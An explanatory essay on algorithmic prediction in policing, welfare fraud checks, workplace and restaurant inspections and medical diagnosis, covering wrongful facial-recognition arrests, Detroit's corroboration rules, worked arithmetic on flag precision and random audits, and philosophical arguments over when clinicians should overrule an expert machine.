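The Post knew of eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, and concluded that basic police work would probably have cleared most of them before their arrest. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Missouri, Christopher Gatlin became a suspect in an assault after a search using a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask. The victim had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photograph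 aside and pointed to another man, but chose Gatlin after a detective prompted him to think again. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later ruled that the identification could not be used in court, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Jason Vernau's arrest in Miami had a different cause. The software correctly identified him in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud. An expert checking the face match would only have confirmed it. To catch the error, police needed to compare the time on the video with the time of the fraudulent transaction.

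Seven of the eight people were Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as it did white men. The eight cases are too few, and came to light too haphazardly, to show how much the software contributes to the disparity in arrests.

More cases have emerged since. In June 2026, Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported at least 15 known wrongful arrests. By late September, Garvie had counted at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. These minimum figures cannot show whether such arrests are becoming more common, because a case may take years to become public and nobody knows how many searches police make.

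In the latest case in the count, two police departments received the same lead. Someone had used false identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota, and a facial recognition search matched a photograph from one of the cards to Angela Lipps. She lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Her lawsuit alleges that West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while a Fargo detective obtained a warrant on the same match without checking her travel or financial records. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Fargo's police and city government have acknowledged errors in the investigation.

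Officers can also explain away independent evidence that contradicts a match. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the arresting officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the licensing agency. The officer later testified that the match required corroboration and that there was none.

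The Post found that police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor replied that officers should be free to use common sense when identifying suspects. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom the city's police accused of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, has since sued them. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective compared the video with a mug shot that the software had found and declared that they showed the same man. Osorio had been at work in Nebraska at the time. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026 and ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

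### What Detroit's new rules require

Florence's policy and the warning on the report about Williams both already described a match as only a lead. ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* argues that such warnings have failed. Some officers treated the match as a positive identification anyway, while others took further steps that often made the error worse. In Detroit, officers had repeatedly gone straight from the match to a lineup.

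Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024, paid him $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for four years. Police may now use face recognition only on still images, and only to investigate serious violent crimes and the most severe kind of burglary, which would exclude the theft of the watches.

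The central rule is that an arrest needs "additional independent reliable evidence" beyond a match, even when the match is combined with a lineup. Detectives also need independent evidence before they can hold a lineup, which makes the lineup more useful. If phone records have already raised the probability of guilt to 98 per cent, even a weak identification adds to a strong case. If the records clear the suspect, detectives don't hold the lineup, so no witness can pick him by mistake.

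The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes further changes to lineups. Officers may not tell the witness about the match or use the photograph that the software found, and they must show the photographs one at a time. The ban on telling the witness would have mattered in Williams's case, but the ban on reusing the photograph would not, because the detective had already replaced the expired licence picture with the current one. Showing photographs one at a time discourages witnesses from choosing whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit, but they may still pick a close lookalike.

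The lead report must now disclose any flaws in the probe image and how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database. With that information, a detective or defence lawyer could have noticed that the software had missed Williams's newer picture. Police must give the report to prosecutors whenever anyone is charged.

Some of the new safeguards repeat the original judgment. The rules require the first examiner to "corroborate" a lead with a second examiner and a supervisor, who must both approve it before it goes to a detective. They may catch a careless choice or reject an unusable image, but if an innocent suspect looks like the culprit, they are likely to repeat the first examiner's mistake. The EU's rule that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications has the same limitation. Detroit already required a second examiner's review when its officers arrested Porcha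 Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking in 2023. The victim had picked her from a lineup after a match.

Woodruff sued and lost. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge found her arrest troubling but ruled that her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Detroit's rules no longer allow an arrest based only on a match and a lineup. A 2024 Maryland law requires "independently obtained evidence" in addition to a match, and the ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to make clear that a lineup does not count as such evidence.

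### Cases that police might otherwise abandon

Police reply that face recognition gives them names in cases they could not otherwise solve. This is a serious argument, because a lead that is usually wrong can still be worth checking, like the benefit office's flags. Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, estimated that the technology alone would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. If he was right, one lead in 25 would name the culprit. If each name took a detective three hours to check, all 25 would take 75 hours, which many departments would consider worthwhile for a rape or a murder.

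A name also makes new evidence available, because the police can then check a particular person's phone records, bank transactions and working hours. So having no other evidence before the search does not excuse having none at the time of arrest.

Police may turn to face recognition after months without progress, when a lead is harder to check. By then, companies may have deleted the records that would confirm or refute it, and an innocent person may have forgotten where he was. Police first approached Gatlin eight months after the assault. He thinks he was at home with his family, but cannot prove it. A department that uses the software to revive old cases therefore has more reason to drop a lead it cannot corroborate, even though some guilty people will escape as a result.

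The Post's main example of success is the investigation of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which police say face recognition helped solve. The investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions, but federal investigators also gathered extensive evidence from phone locations and social media. The example shows that matches can be useful when investigators corroborate them, but not how many of the convictions depended on a match. Few local departments can put as much effort into a shoplifting case.

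Counting convictions would not adequately measure the benefit, because some defendants may plead guilty to crimes they did not commit. Garvie notes that Parks considered doing so for fear of a 20-year sentence. A department would need to record every search, whether it produced a name, and what independent evidence later supported or contradicted that name. According to the Post, few departments keep records of their use of the technology. Detroit has logged requests for searches since 2017, and the settlement required it to audit the arrests and warrants that followed from leads up to August 2023. The auditors had to look for independent evidence in each case and notify prosecutors where they found none. Such an audit can identify arrests made on too little evidence, but it covers only arrests and warrants, so it leaves out the leads that detectives checked and rejected.

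## Do predictions save inspectors and caseworkers work or add to it?

A detective who rejects a false match has still spent hours on it, and so has an official who clears an honest claimant. Suppose a full inquiry at the benefit office, with an interview, calls to employers and a home visit, takes five hours and always reveals the truth. Investigating all 10,000 files would take 50,000 hours and find 100 frauds. Investigating only the 500 flagged files would take 2,500 hours, 95 per cent less, and find 80 of them.

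### What the office did before

Few offices could investigate every file, so most of that saving is hypothetical. A more useful comparison is with what officials did before they had the model. Suppose they used to investigate 500 files a year, chosen from tips and their own suspicions, and found 30 frauds. If they investigate the model's 500 flags instead, they work the same hours and find 50 more frauds. If the office would rather save time, it can find the same 30 frauds from about 188 flags, which takes 940 hours.

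The office loses much of this benefit if it adds the flags to its existing work, or adds paperwork to the flags.

| What the office does | Inquiries | Hours | Frauds found | Hours per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates every file | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Investigates the officials' own picks | 500 | 2,500 | 30 | 83 |
| Investigates the flags | 500 | 2,500 | 80 | 31 |
| Investigates the flags and spends an hour writing reasons for each one it dismisses | 500 | 2,920 | 80 | 37 |
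| Investigates the flags and the officials' own picks | 956 | 4,780 | 86 | 56 |

The last row assumes that officials are no better or worse at spotting the frauds the model misses than the ones it flags, so the model has already flagged 24 of the 30 frauds they find. Keeping the old inquiries takes another 2,280 hours and finds only 6 more frauds, at 380 hours each. The yield is low because of this overlap, not because the officials have become worse at choosing files. They would add more if their tips concerned things the model cannot detect, such as cash wages.

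An office may also receive more flags than it can investigate. With only 1,500 hours, it could investigate 300 of the 500 flags and, if it chose them at random, find 48 frauds. Suppose an official instead spends half an hour reading each flagged file to decide which to investigate. The reading takes 250 hours and leaves time for 250 investigations, so more than 19 per cent of the files she chooses must be fraudulent for the office to find more frauds than it would by choosing at random. If she is only rereading records the model has already used, the office could probably find more by starting with the highest scores.

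### When a flag is worth pursuing

A flag is worth pursuing if

precision × benefit of a find > cost of the inquiry.

If an hour of an official's time costs £40, a five-hour inquiry costs £200. At a precision of 16 per cent, each fraud found costs an average of £1,250 in inquiries, so finding one must be worth more than that to justify the work.

The office should apply this rule to the weakest flags it plans to investigate rather than to the average flag. Suppose a find is worth £1,500, and 40 of the 100 highest-scoring flags are fraudulent but only 40 of the other 400. The average flag is then worth £240, more than the £200 cost of investigating it, but the 400 lower-scoring flags are worth only £150 each. The office would gain £40,000 after costs by investigating only the top 100 flags, compared with £20,000 by investigating all 500.

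The cost should also include the harm to honest people. If an inquiry delays an honest claimant's payments and the office values that harm at £100, the average cost of a flag rises from £200 to £284. The average flag is then no longer worth pursuing, though the best 100 still are.

Checking a flag also takes time away from other work. Suppose a city installs microphones that detect gunshots and promises to send a patrol car to every alert. If one in ten alerts leads to a victim or a weapon, compared with one in four emergency calls, an officer sent to an alert may arrive late at a more important call. The city could report more finds from the microphones each year while the police found fewer victims and weapons overall. A bank that had to review every payment its software marked as suspicious could have the same problem.

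### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

Good estimates of what inspections achieve are rare, because the places inspectors choose usually differ from those they don't. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) avoided this problem by choosing workplaces to inspect by lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses that lottery to measure how inspections affected injuries and to test whether a model could have chosen better targets.

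OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates. Each area office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many workplaces at random from the office's list, according to the online appendix to Johnson and colleagues' study. Using lists from 2001 to 2010, the researchers compared 6,977 cases in which a workplace was selected and 9,164 in which it was not.

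On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that the reduction was worth about $125,000 to society, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. The ratio excludes what employers spent on safety afterwards.

Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* gives a more cautious reading of the same research, which Arnold Ventures funded. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, an inspection prevented only 0.8 injuries over about four years, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative because it does not adjust for OSHA's later inspections of 24 per cent of the comparison workplaces. Even if 0.8 is right, an inspection would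 be worth about $42,000 at the same value per injury, about 12 times its cost.

OSHA's lists relied on old information. The 2008 list, for example, used injuries from 2006. The researchers estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if a machine-learning model had chosen the workplaces. Their article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. Choosing workplaces by their average injury rate over four years would also have prevented many more injuries than OSHA's method did. Neither method would have reduced the inspectors' workload, since the gain comes from sending them to different workplaces.

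The greatest gain came from predicting where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, which is not necessarily where the most injuries happen. Suppose one factory would have 30 injuries without an inspection, and an inspection would prevent 3 per cent of them, while another would have 12 and an inspection would prevent 20 per cent. Inspecting the first would prevent 0.9 injuries, and inspecting the second would prevent 2.4. For OSHA, however, choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries worked nearly as well.

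Homelessness services face a similar choice. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the rules often favour the most vulnerable household, while managers judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed. Caseworkers therefore cannot use a score that ranks households by need to work out where a place would help most.

The doubled benefit is an estimate from past data, and OSHA never used the new lists. The researchers found that a model trained on the 2001 to 2006 lists would have brought similar benefits on later lists, so the result does not depend on information that OSHA lacked at the time. But employers reported their own injuries, and they might report fewer if they learned that the reports determined whom OSHA inspected.

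### Boston's restaurant inspectors

A better list of places to inspect helps only if inspectors use it. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-week trial in 2016 by the department that inspects Boston's restaurants. A later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), gives more detailed results. The city's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit each restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40 per cent of them.

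At the start of each two-week period, inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then added equal numbers of restaurants from two other rankings, one based on each restaurant's average number of past violations and the other on a machine-learning model that also used information from the review site Yelp. The city shuffled the combined list and asked the inspectors to work down it. It said data had helped choose the additional restaurants, but did not mention an algorithm.

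The table shows what happened to restaurants that only one method ranked in its top 20. A minor violation counts as 1 point, and a serious one, such as inadequate refrigeration, counts as 5.

| Who or what ranked the restaurant highly | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points when visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Average of past violations only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
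| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

The rankings identified restaurants with many more violations, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them. The simple average seemed to do as well as the model, although the trial was too small to rule out a large difference.

The trial also shows how predictions can add to a workload. Inspectors received their own choices plus restaurants from both rankings, so a list could be three times as long as the one they had written. They visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants. The city then filled later lists with unvisited restaurants from earlier ones, up to a maximum of 47. With far more restaurants than they could visit, inspectors mostly chose the ones they had originally wanted to visit.

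Inspectors most often explained this by saying that the recommendations ignored travel. But a recommended restaurant was often closer than the one they drove to next. They also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding the most serious violations. They may simply have trusted their own rules of thumb. They reportedly associated violations with older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants, and the restaurants they prioritised had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 for the model's choices.

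Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, so the gain from following the rankings in full might have been smaller than the gain in the table. Inspectors also have purposes other than finding violations. The 2019 version reports that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which a city might consider unfair even if inspectors found more violations that way.

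All 29 inspection departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed left the choice to their inspectors, as Boston did. In one department that had adopted algorithmic recommendations, 39 per cent of 36 inspectors had never used them and only four used them every week. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), extends the interviews to 55 departments and concludes that inspectors in the trial overrode recommendations partly to serve other objectives, but did not improve outcomes by doing so.

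### Scores that officers have to explain

Boston's inspectors could easily leave a recommended restaurant for later, but police officers may find it harder to ignore a score that marks someone as dangerous. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in 2018 at an English force that had used such scores since 2016. These officers were among the system's keenest users, so their colleagues may have been less enthusiastic about it.

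The force adopted the scores after budget cuts, to decide which offenders to deal with first. Software estimates a person's risk of reoffending from the last two years of recorded offences, then multiplies it by a harm score. The harm score is the sum of the values given to all the person's past offences, such as 100 for murder and 40 for burglary. At the same risk of reoffending, someone with three burglaries (120) therefore ranks above someone with one murder (100). The ranking depends on the force's view of how harms add up as well as on the predicted risk.

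Officers valued the scores as protection against missing something. In one case, they had treated a threat between two brothers as minor until a colleague noticed a high score. The younger brother's record suggested that he might really use a knife, and the police put stronger safeguards in place. But the scores also gave officers a new worry, that they would be blamed for not acting on one. A chief inspector imagined being asked after a tragedy, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" At meetings to assign work, officers felt they had to justify ignoring a high score. Reviewing the score and recording why they had taken no action made the decision easier to defend, whether or not it made anyone safer.

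If the benefit office counted only inquiries, its calculation would leave out the time this takes. Officers also had to correct the data. One woman appeared on a most-wanted list because police had arrested her with more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry, although they never charged her. An officer noticed the mistake and had her removed. In the past, such an error might have stayed in a paper file without affecting anyone, but now it could change a person's score.

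Knowing who has the highest scores does not give the police more time to deal with them. The chief inspector said that working with one person could take three to six months, while new names appeared at the top of the list every few weeks. He had no policy for choosing whom to work with and relied on instinct. Marciniak worries that cuts to social services also left the police with fewer ways to help people, making arrests and restrictive court orders more likely.

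### The case against risk profiling

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely individuals or groups are to break a law or rule. According to the report, supporters say that risk profiling makes decisions more objective and consistent, makes services more efficient, and directs scarce staff to where they are most needed.

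Amnesty International replies that the data reflect past discrimination. If officials have investigated one group more than others, its members will appear in the records more often, and a model trained on those records will select people who resemble them. Developers also cannot observe risk itself, so they use substitutes, such as a new arrest in place of a new crime. The organisation argues that neither better data nor technical corrections can remove these biases completely. People wrongly selected by a model may face distress, stigma, delayed benefits and debt.

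It also finds remarkably little published evidence that risk profiling works in practice. The inspection studies do not settle whether it does, because OSHA's doubled benefit is an estimate and most of the possible gain in Boston's restaurant inspections was never achieved. Both studies also concern businesses, which can usually bear an unnecessary visit more easily than a family on benefits can bear a fraud inquiry. Although the studies are good evidence that records can help an agency choose where to send its inspectors, they are weak evidence that a welfare office should use a model to choose whom to investigate.

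A welfare office that gave up its model would still have to choose files somehow. Officials' suspicions may be just as biased and are harder to examine. Choosing at random treats everyone alike, but 2,500 hours of random inquiries at the benefit office would find about 5 frauds instead of 80. The office could also look for concrete discrepancies, such as wages that an employer has reported and the claimant has not. Amnesty International's definition of algorithmic risk profiling covers selection based mainly on group probabilities, as opposed to individual behaviour that concretely indicates fraud. If discrepancies reveal most frauds, a ban on such profiling would leave few additional frauds undetected. If most frauds leave no such trace, the office would miss many more, and would have to weigh them against the harm to the 420 honest people it would otherwise investigate.

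### What an office never learns

Records can also mislead an office whose officials have no prejudice. If the office investigates only the 500 flagged claimants, it learns nothing about the other 9,500. It knows that it found 80 frauds, but not whether it missed 20 or 200. This is the selective labels problem that makes bail decisions hard to assess, and here it can also make the next model less accurate.

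Suppose the office serves two districts, North and South, each with 5,000 files and 50 frauds. It investigates 400 files in North and 100 in South, chosen at random within each district, and finds 4 frauds in North and 1 in South. If developers train a model on these data and treat every uninvestigated file as honest, North will appear to have four times as much fraud as South. An office that follows the model will send more officials to North, where they will find more frauds and seem to prove the model right.

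The developers can avoid this mistake by dividing the frauds by the number of inquiries, which gives 1 per cent in both districts. They cannot calculate that rate for a kind of file that nobody has investigated. If people invent a new fraud that the model does not recognise, the office will not flag their files, and its records will never contain the examples the model needs to learn to detect this fraud.

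Glaeser and colleagues warn that a restaurant's past violations may partly reflect how strict its inspector was. A ranking based on those violations would then send inspectors back to restaurants that strict inspectors had visited, even if other restaurants were dirtier.

### Checking files at random

An office can find out what fraud the model misses by investigating some unflagged files at random. This takes a lot of work when fraud is rare. Checking 200 of the 9,500 unflagged files takes 1,000 hours, and if the model has missed 20 frauds, the office will most likely find none. Investigators would find 32 frauds if they spent those hours on flagged files.

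If the office finds no fraud in 200 files, it can be fairly confident that the model has not missed as many as 200 frauds, because if it had, the chance of finding none would be between 1 and 2 per cent. But up to about 140 missed frauds would remain plausible by the usual 95 per cent standard. To lower that figure to 50, the office would have to check about 550 files and find none. That would take 2,750 hours, more than it spends on all its flags.

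Random checks are therefore better at revealing a serious failure than at measuring a good model precisely. The office can make them more useful by checking some files at a higher rate than others. For example, it might check one in 20 of the 1,000 files that scored just below the threshold, where missed frauds are most likely, and one in 100 of the other 8,500. That makes 135 checks a year, or 675 hours. Each fraud found in the first group would then count as about 20 in the estimate, and each one found in the second as about 100. A single find could change the estimate a lot, so the office would need to combine several years of results. It would also be investigating people it had no reason to suspect, nearly all of them honest. If the inquiries do serious harm, the office may have reason to use a gentler check, such as asking for one document.

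An office gives up less by choosing cases at random when it already has more flags than it can investigate. Suppose it can investigate 300 of its 500 flags. In the example where the top 100 flags contain 40 frauds, taking the highest scores first would find 60 frauds, while a lottery would find 48. The office would find 12 fewer frauds but learn how often its flags are right at every score, including the low ones. OSHA's lottery worked in much the same way, and it also let researchers measure what inspections achieved by comparing the workplaces it selected with those it passed over.

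A lottery among flagged cases provides no information about the unflagged ones, however. OSHA partly dealt with this by adding to its lists each year some workplaces that had not answered the survey, and some that had reported very low injury rates, to test whether those reports were reliable. It also checked a random sample of survey responses against employers' injury logs and could fine them for inaccurate reports. Checking a log takes less work than inspecting a factory, and it tests the data the ranking depends on.

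## Should the human or the machine prevail when they disagree?

An office can learn from random checks how often its model is wrong, but only after it has decided the cases. An official who disagrees with a score has to act before anyone knows whether she or the model is right. If the model has the better record, perhaps she should always defer to it. Millar and Kerr argued for something close to this in a 2012 conference paper, published in 2016.

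### The case for giving way

Millar and Kerr call a machine an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with better results, on average, than the average human expert. It doesn't have to explain its answers. Human experts can't fully describe their skill as a set of rules either, which is why scientists often fail to repeat an experiment from the written method and have to learn it by working beside someone who has done it. Watson's programmers could read its code but couldn't predict its answers, and Millar and Kerr regard this as a weak form of the same unwritten knowledge.

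Millar and Kerr then appeal to evidence-based practice, the principle that professionals should do whatever the best evidence suggests will work. A pharmacist who knows that one drug treats a high fever better than another should recommend the better drug. By the same reasoning, a hospital with good evidence that a machine diagnoses better than its doctors should act on the machine's diagnoses. They call this the "normative pull" of evidence. Anyone who resists it has to defend a choice that will probably lead to worse results.

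Millar and Kerr's argument covers only urgent decisions, such as emergency diagnoses, in which the human has time to disagree with the machine but not to work out why they disagree. They consider disagreement relatively unproblematic when there is time to compare reasons. They also exclude clear malfunctions, such as Watson's placing Toronto in the United States.

That leaves four combinations of right and wrong answers. Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right 90% of the time and a human who is right 70% of the time. The table applies those figures to 100 yes-or-no questions, assuming that the two make errors independently.

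| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

When the human and the machine agree, nobody has to choose between them, and if both are wrong, Millar and Kerr consider the human at least as blameworthy as the machine. In the 27 cases where only the machine is right, a doctor can cite its record to justify following it, but she has no comparable defence if she overrules it and harms the patient.

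Millar and Kerr argue that a successful override is always moral luck, the philosophers' term for cases in which our moral judgment of someone depends on something outside her control. The 7 cases where only the human is right seem to show the value of an override, but when the doctor had to decide, she had no way to tell them from the other 27. She is like a doctor who chooses the less effective drug and whose patient happens to recover.

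### What an average leaves out

The arithmetic supports Millar and Kerr's case against always letting the human prevail. She and the machine disagree in 34 cases, and the machine is right in 27 of them, so her veto reduces the number of correct answers from 90 to 70. The veto would lose the same 20 correct answers even if their errors were not independent. If the two never made the same mistake, the machine would be right in 30 of 40 disagreements. If the human got wrong every case that the machine got wrong, the machine would be right in all 20 disagreements.

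But suppose that in 4 of the 34 disagreements she knows a fact the machine lacks, and she is right in 3 of those 4. If she overrides the machine only in those 4 cases, she corrects three mistakes and introduces one, which brings the total to 92. In the other 30 disagreements she is right only 4 times and should defer to the machine.

She can expect these overrides to succeed three times in four before she knows how any of them will turn out, so their success is not moral luck. Evidence-based practice even recommends them, because a record for all cases is weaker evidence about this patient than a record for patients like this one. Millar and Kerr themselves quote a definition of evidence-based medicine that combines research findings with the individual clinician's expertise.

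They anticipate a doctor who claims to have clearly better evidence than the machine. They answer that when experts disagree, both sides usually have reasons that look clear to them, so the claim doesn't help anyone choose. This is a good answer to a doctor who can point only to her confidence, but a poor one to a doctor who has just learned that the patient takes blood thinners, because her colleagues can check that fact and whether the machine had it.

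Another problem is that the definition of an expert machine compares it with the average human expert. A specialist who is right 95 per cent of the time would be right in about two-thirds of her disagreements with the machine in the example. Millar and Kerr accept that a senior doctor's record can settle a dispute with a junior doctor, and the same reasoning would let some specialists overrule an expert machine.

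### Recognising the exceptions

The doctor can easily lose this gain of two correct answers. If she also overrides the machine in 8 of the other 30 disagreements, wrongly believing that she has special information, she will be right in about 1 of those 8, and the number of correct answers will fall to 86. Three mistaken overrides are enough to cancel the benefit of the four good ones. The bail studies suggest that many professionals would make this mistake, since most judges in one study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

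A doctor may not know which facts the machine lacks. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an imaginary system, PE-TER, that recommends treatment for blood clots in the lung. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. She can see that he is stable, and he has told her that he worries about bleeding because he has had bad experiences with such drugs.

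PE-TER probably had no data on the patient's appearance or his account of those experiences, but it may have had his history of bleeding. If its recommendation already reflects that history, Dr Parker will count the same fact twice when she overrules the recommendation because of it. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of evidence such a system can process, the harder it is for a doctor to tell how much weight each one received. A hospital could at least give its doctors a list of the inputs, so they know which of their reasons cannot have affected the recommendation.

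The hospital could also record the reason for each override and check which reasons lead to better decisions. On a yes-or-no question, a reason is good enough if overrides based on it are right more than half the time. Three correct overrides out of four is weak evidence, because a doctor who tossed a coin would do at least that well 31 per cent of the time. The same doctor would get at least 30 out of 40 right only about once in a thousand attempts. At four overrides per 100 cases, the hospital would need 1,000 cases to collect 40 overrides, assuming that it eventually learned the right answer in each one.

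A fact that justifies overruling the machine might later be added to its inputs, making the exception unnecessary. The remaining exceptions will tend to be as rare as the broken leg in Meehl's example. We trust a person to overrule the machine in that case because everyone understands how a plaster cast keeps a professor away from the cinema. An unusual fact that makes the outcome only slightly more or less likely doesn't justify the same confidence.

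Even perfect overrides could correct only ten answers in 100 from a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, and only one in 100 from a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time. Human supervision is probably least reliable when the machine is good enough that people stop checking it but still makes mistakes they should catch. If the stakes are high, an office with such a machine may do better to have a person do part of the task herself, such as interviewing the claimant, than to ask her to watch for errors.

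### Is the machine a peer?

Sometimes neither the human nor the machine has a clearly better record. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently with similar confidence. They discuss this as peer disagreement, which they define as a disagreement between two equally competent parties in some field (quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*). The dermatologist cannot see how the algorithm reached its answer, so she doesn't know how much weight it deserves.

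According to Pozzi and colleagues, Grote and Berens think it would seem reasonable for a doctor to defer to the algorithm because it has probably learned from several expert clinicians. That is a reason to trust it over a single doctor, but also to expect it to repeat mistakes those experts share. Pozzi and colleagues count Grote and Berens among the supporters of deference, although Grote and Berens mainly claim that algorithms bring trade-offs in both knowledge and ethics instead of simply improving doctors' decisions.

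A doctor's disagreement can be useful even if the machine should prevail. In the example where the machine is 90 per cent accurate and the doctor 70 per cent, the machine is right in 95 per cent of the cases where the doctor agrees with it and 79 per cent of the cases where she doesn't. A hospital that would act on a judgment with a 95 per cent chance of being right might reasonably order another test if the chance were 79 per cent.

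*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model", in which the hospital could add the machine's and the doctor's probabilities for each diagnosis, then rescale the totals to sum to 100 per cent. If the machine puts a diagnosis at 90 per cent and the doctor puts it at 30 per cent, the result is 60 per cent. This is too cautious if the two opinions are independent and as reliable as those figures imply. If the diagnosis started at even odds, the probability should then be 79 per cent.

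Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a machine can be a peer. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one of them changes her mind or they agree on a further test, but no argument from a doctor will change a machine's output. If she adjusted its settings until the answer looked sensible to her, she would only be confirming her own opinion. Software that shows which features most affected the output helps only a little, because she has to use her own assumptions to turn those features into a medical reason. She must therefore take account of a diagnosis that she can neither question nor simply ignore, and she has to justify the final decision.

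Kempt and Nagel illustrate the problem with a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion. The colleague has an excellent record, disagrees with her, and dies before he can explain why. They say that the first doctor may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. But if his record is much better than hers, the patient would probably be safer with his diagnosis. His death leaves nobody to defend his opinion, but it doesn't affect whether the opinion is correct.

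### Calling in a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If the machine contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis, the hospital must ask another doctor. If the machine confirms the diagnosis, nobody has to do anything further.

Suppose a second doctor settles the 34 disagreements and, like the first, is right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. She will decide about 24 of them correctly, which, with the 63 correct agreements, makes 87 correct diagnoses in 100. The hospital does much better than it would with one doctor and needs the second for only about a third of its patients. But it would have reached 90 by following the machine. To match that figure, the second doctor would have to be right in 79 per cent of the disagreements.

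The rule works better when the machine is about as good as the doctors. If all three are right 80 per cent of the time, the rule is right about 90 per cent of the time. Real doctors will gain less, because they share training and habits and sometimes make the same mistakes.

Kempt and Nagel would not accept accuracy as the only test. They want people to remain responsible, and they argue that a machine's record can determine which side prevails without resolving the disagreement. They make an exception for places with no doctors, where the need for medical care outweighs their concern about responsibility.

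The rule is also hard to apply to the urgent cases that Millar and Kerr had in mind. Pozzi and colleagues note that treatment for a clot in the lung has to start promptly, and a second doctor might recommend yet another treatment instead of settling the dispute.

Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, that the burden of proof should be symmetrical. In a later article with Pozzi, they object that the rule treats the machine as a way to confirm the doctor's opinion, although the two can agree and both be wrong. This is a sound warning, but it doesn't defeat the rule. In the example, the doctor and the machine are both wrong in 3 of their 66 agreements, while at least one of them is wrong in all 34 disagreements. A hospital with only a few hours of a second doctor's time should use them on the disagreements.

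However, agreement is good evidence only if the doctor reaches her diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, expect that some doctors will look at the machine's answer first and work backwards to a diagnosis that fits it. The disagreements would then disappear, and no second doctor would be consulted. They suggest relying on professional ethics or designing the system so that it only reacts to a doctor's diagnosis. The design is safer, since a busy doctor may not notice how much an answer on the screen has influenced her.

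### What the machine has authority over

Philosophers sometimes use "authority" to mean something stricter than having a better record. Pozzi and colleagues cite Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's statement gives the listener a reason to disregard her other evidence. If the machine were an authority in this sense, the doctor would have to ignore even the four facts the machine lacked, and the hospital would lose the two correct answers she could have added.

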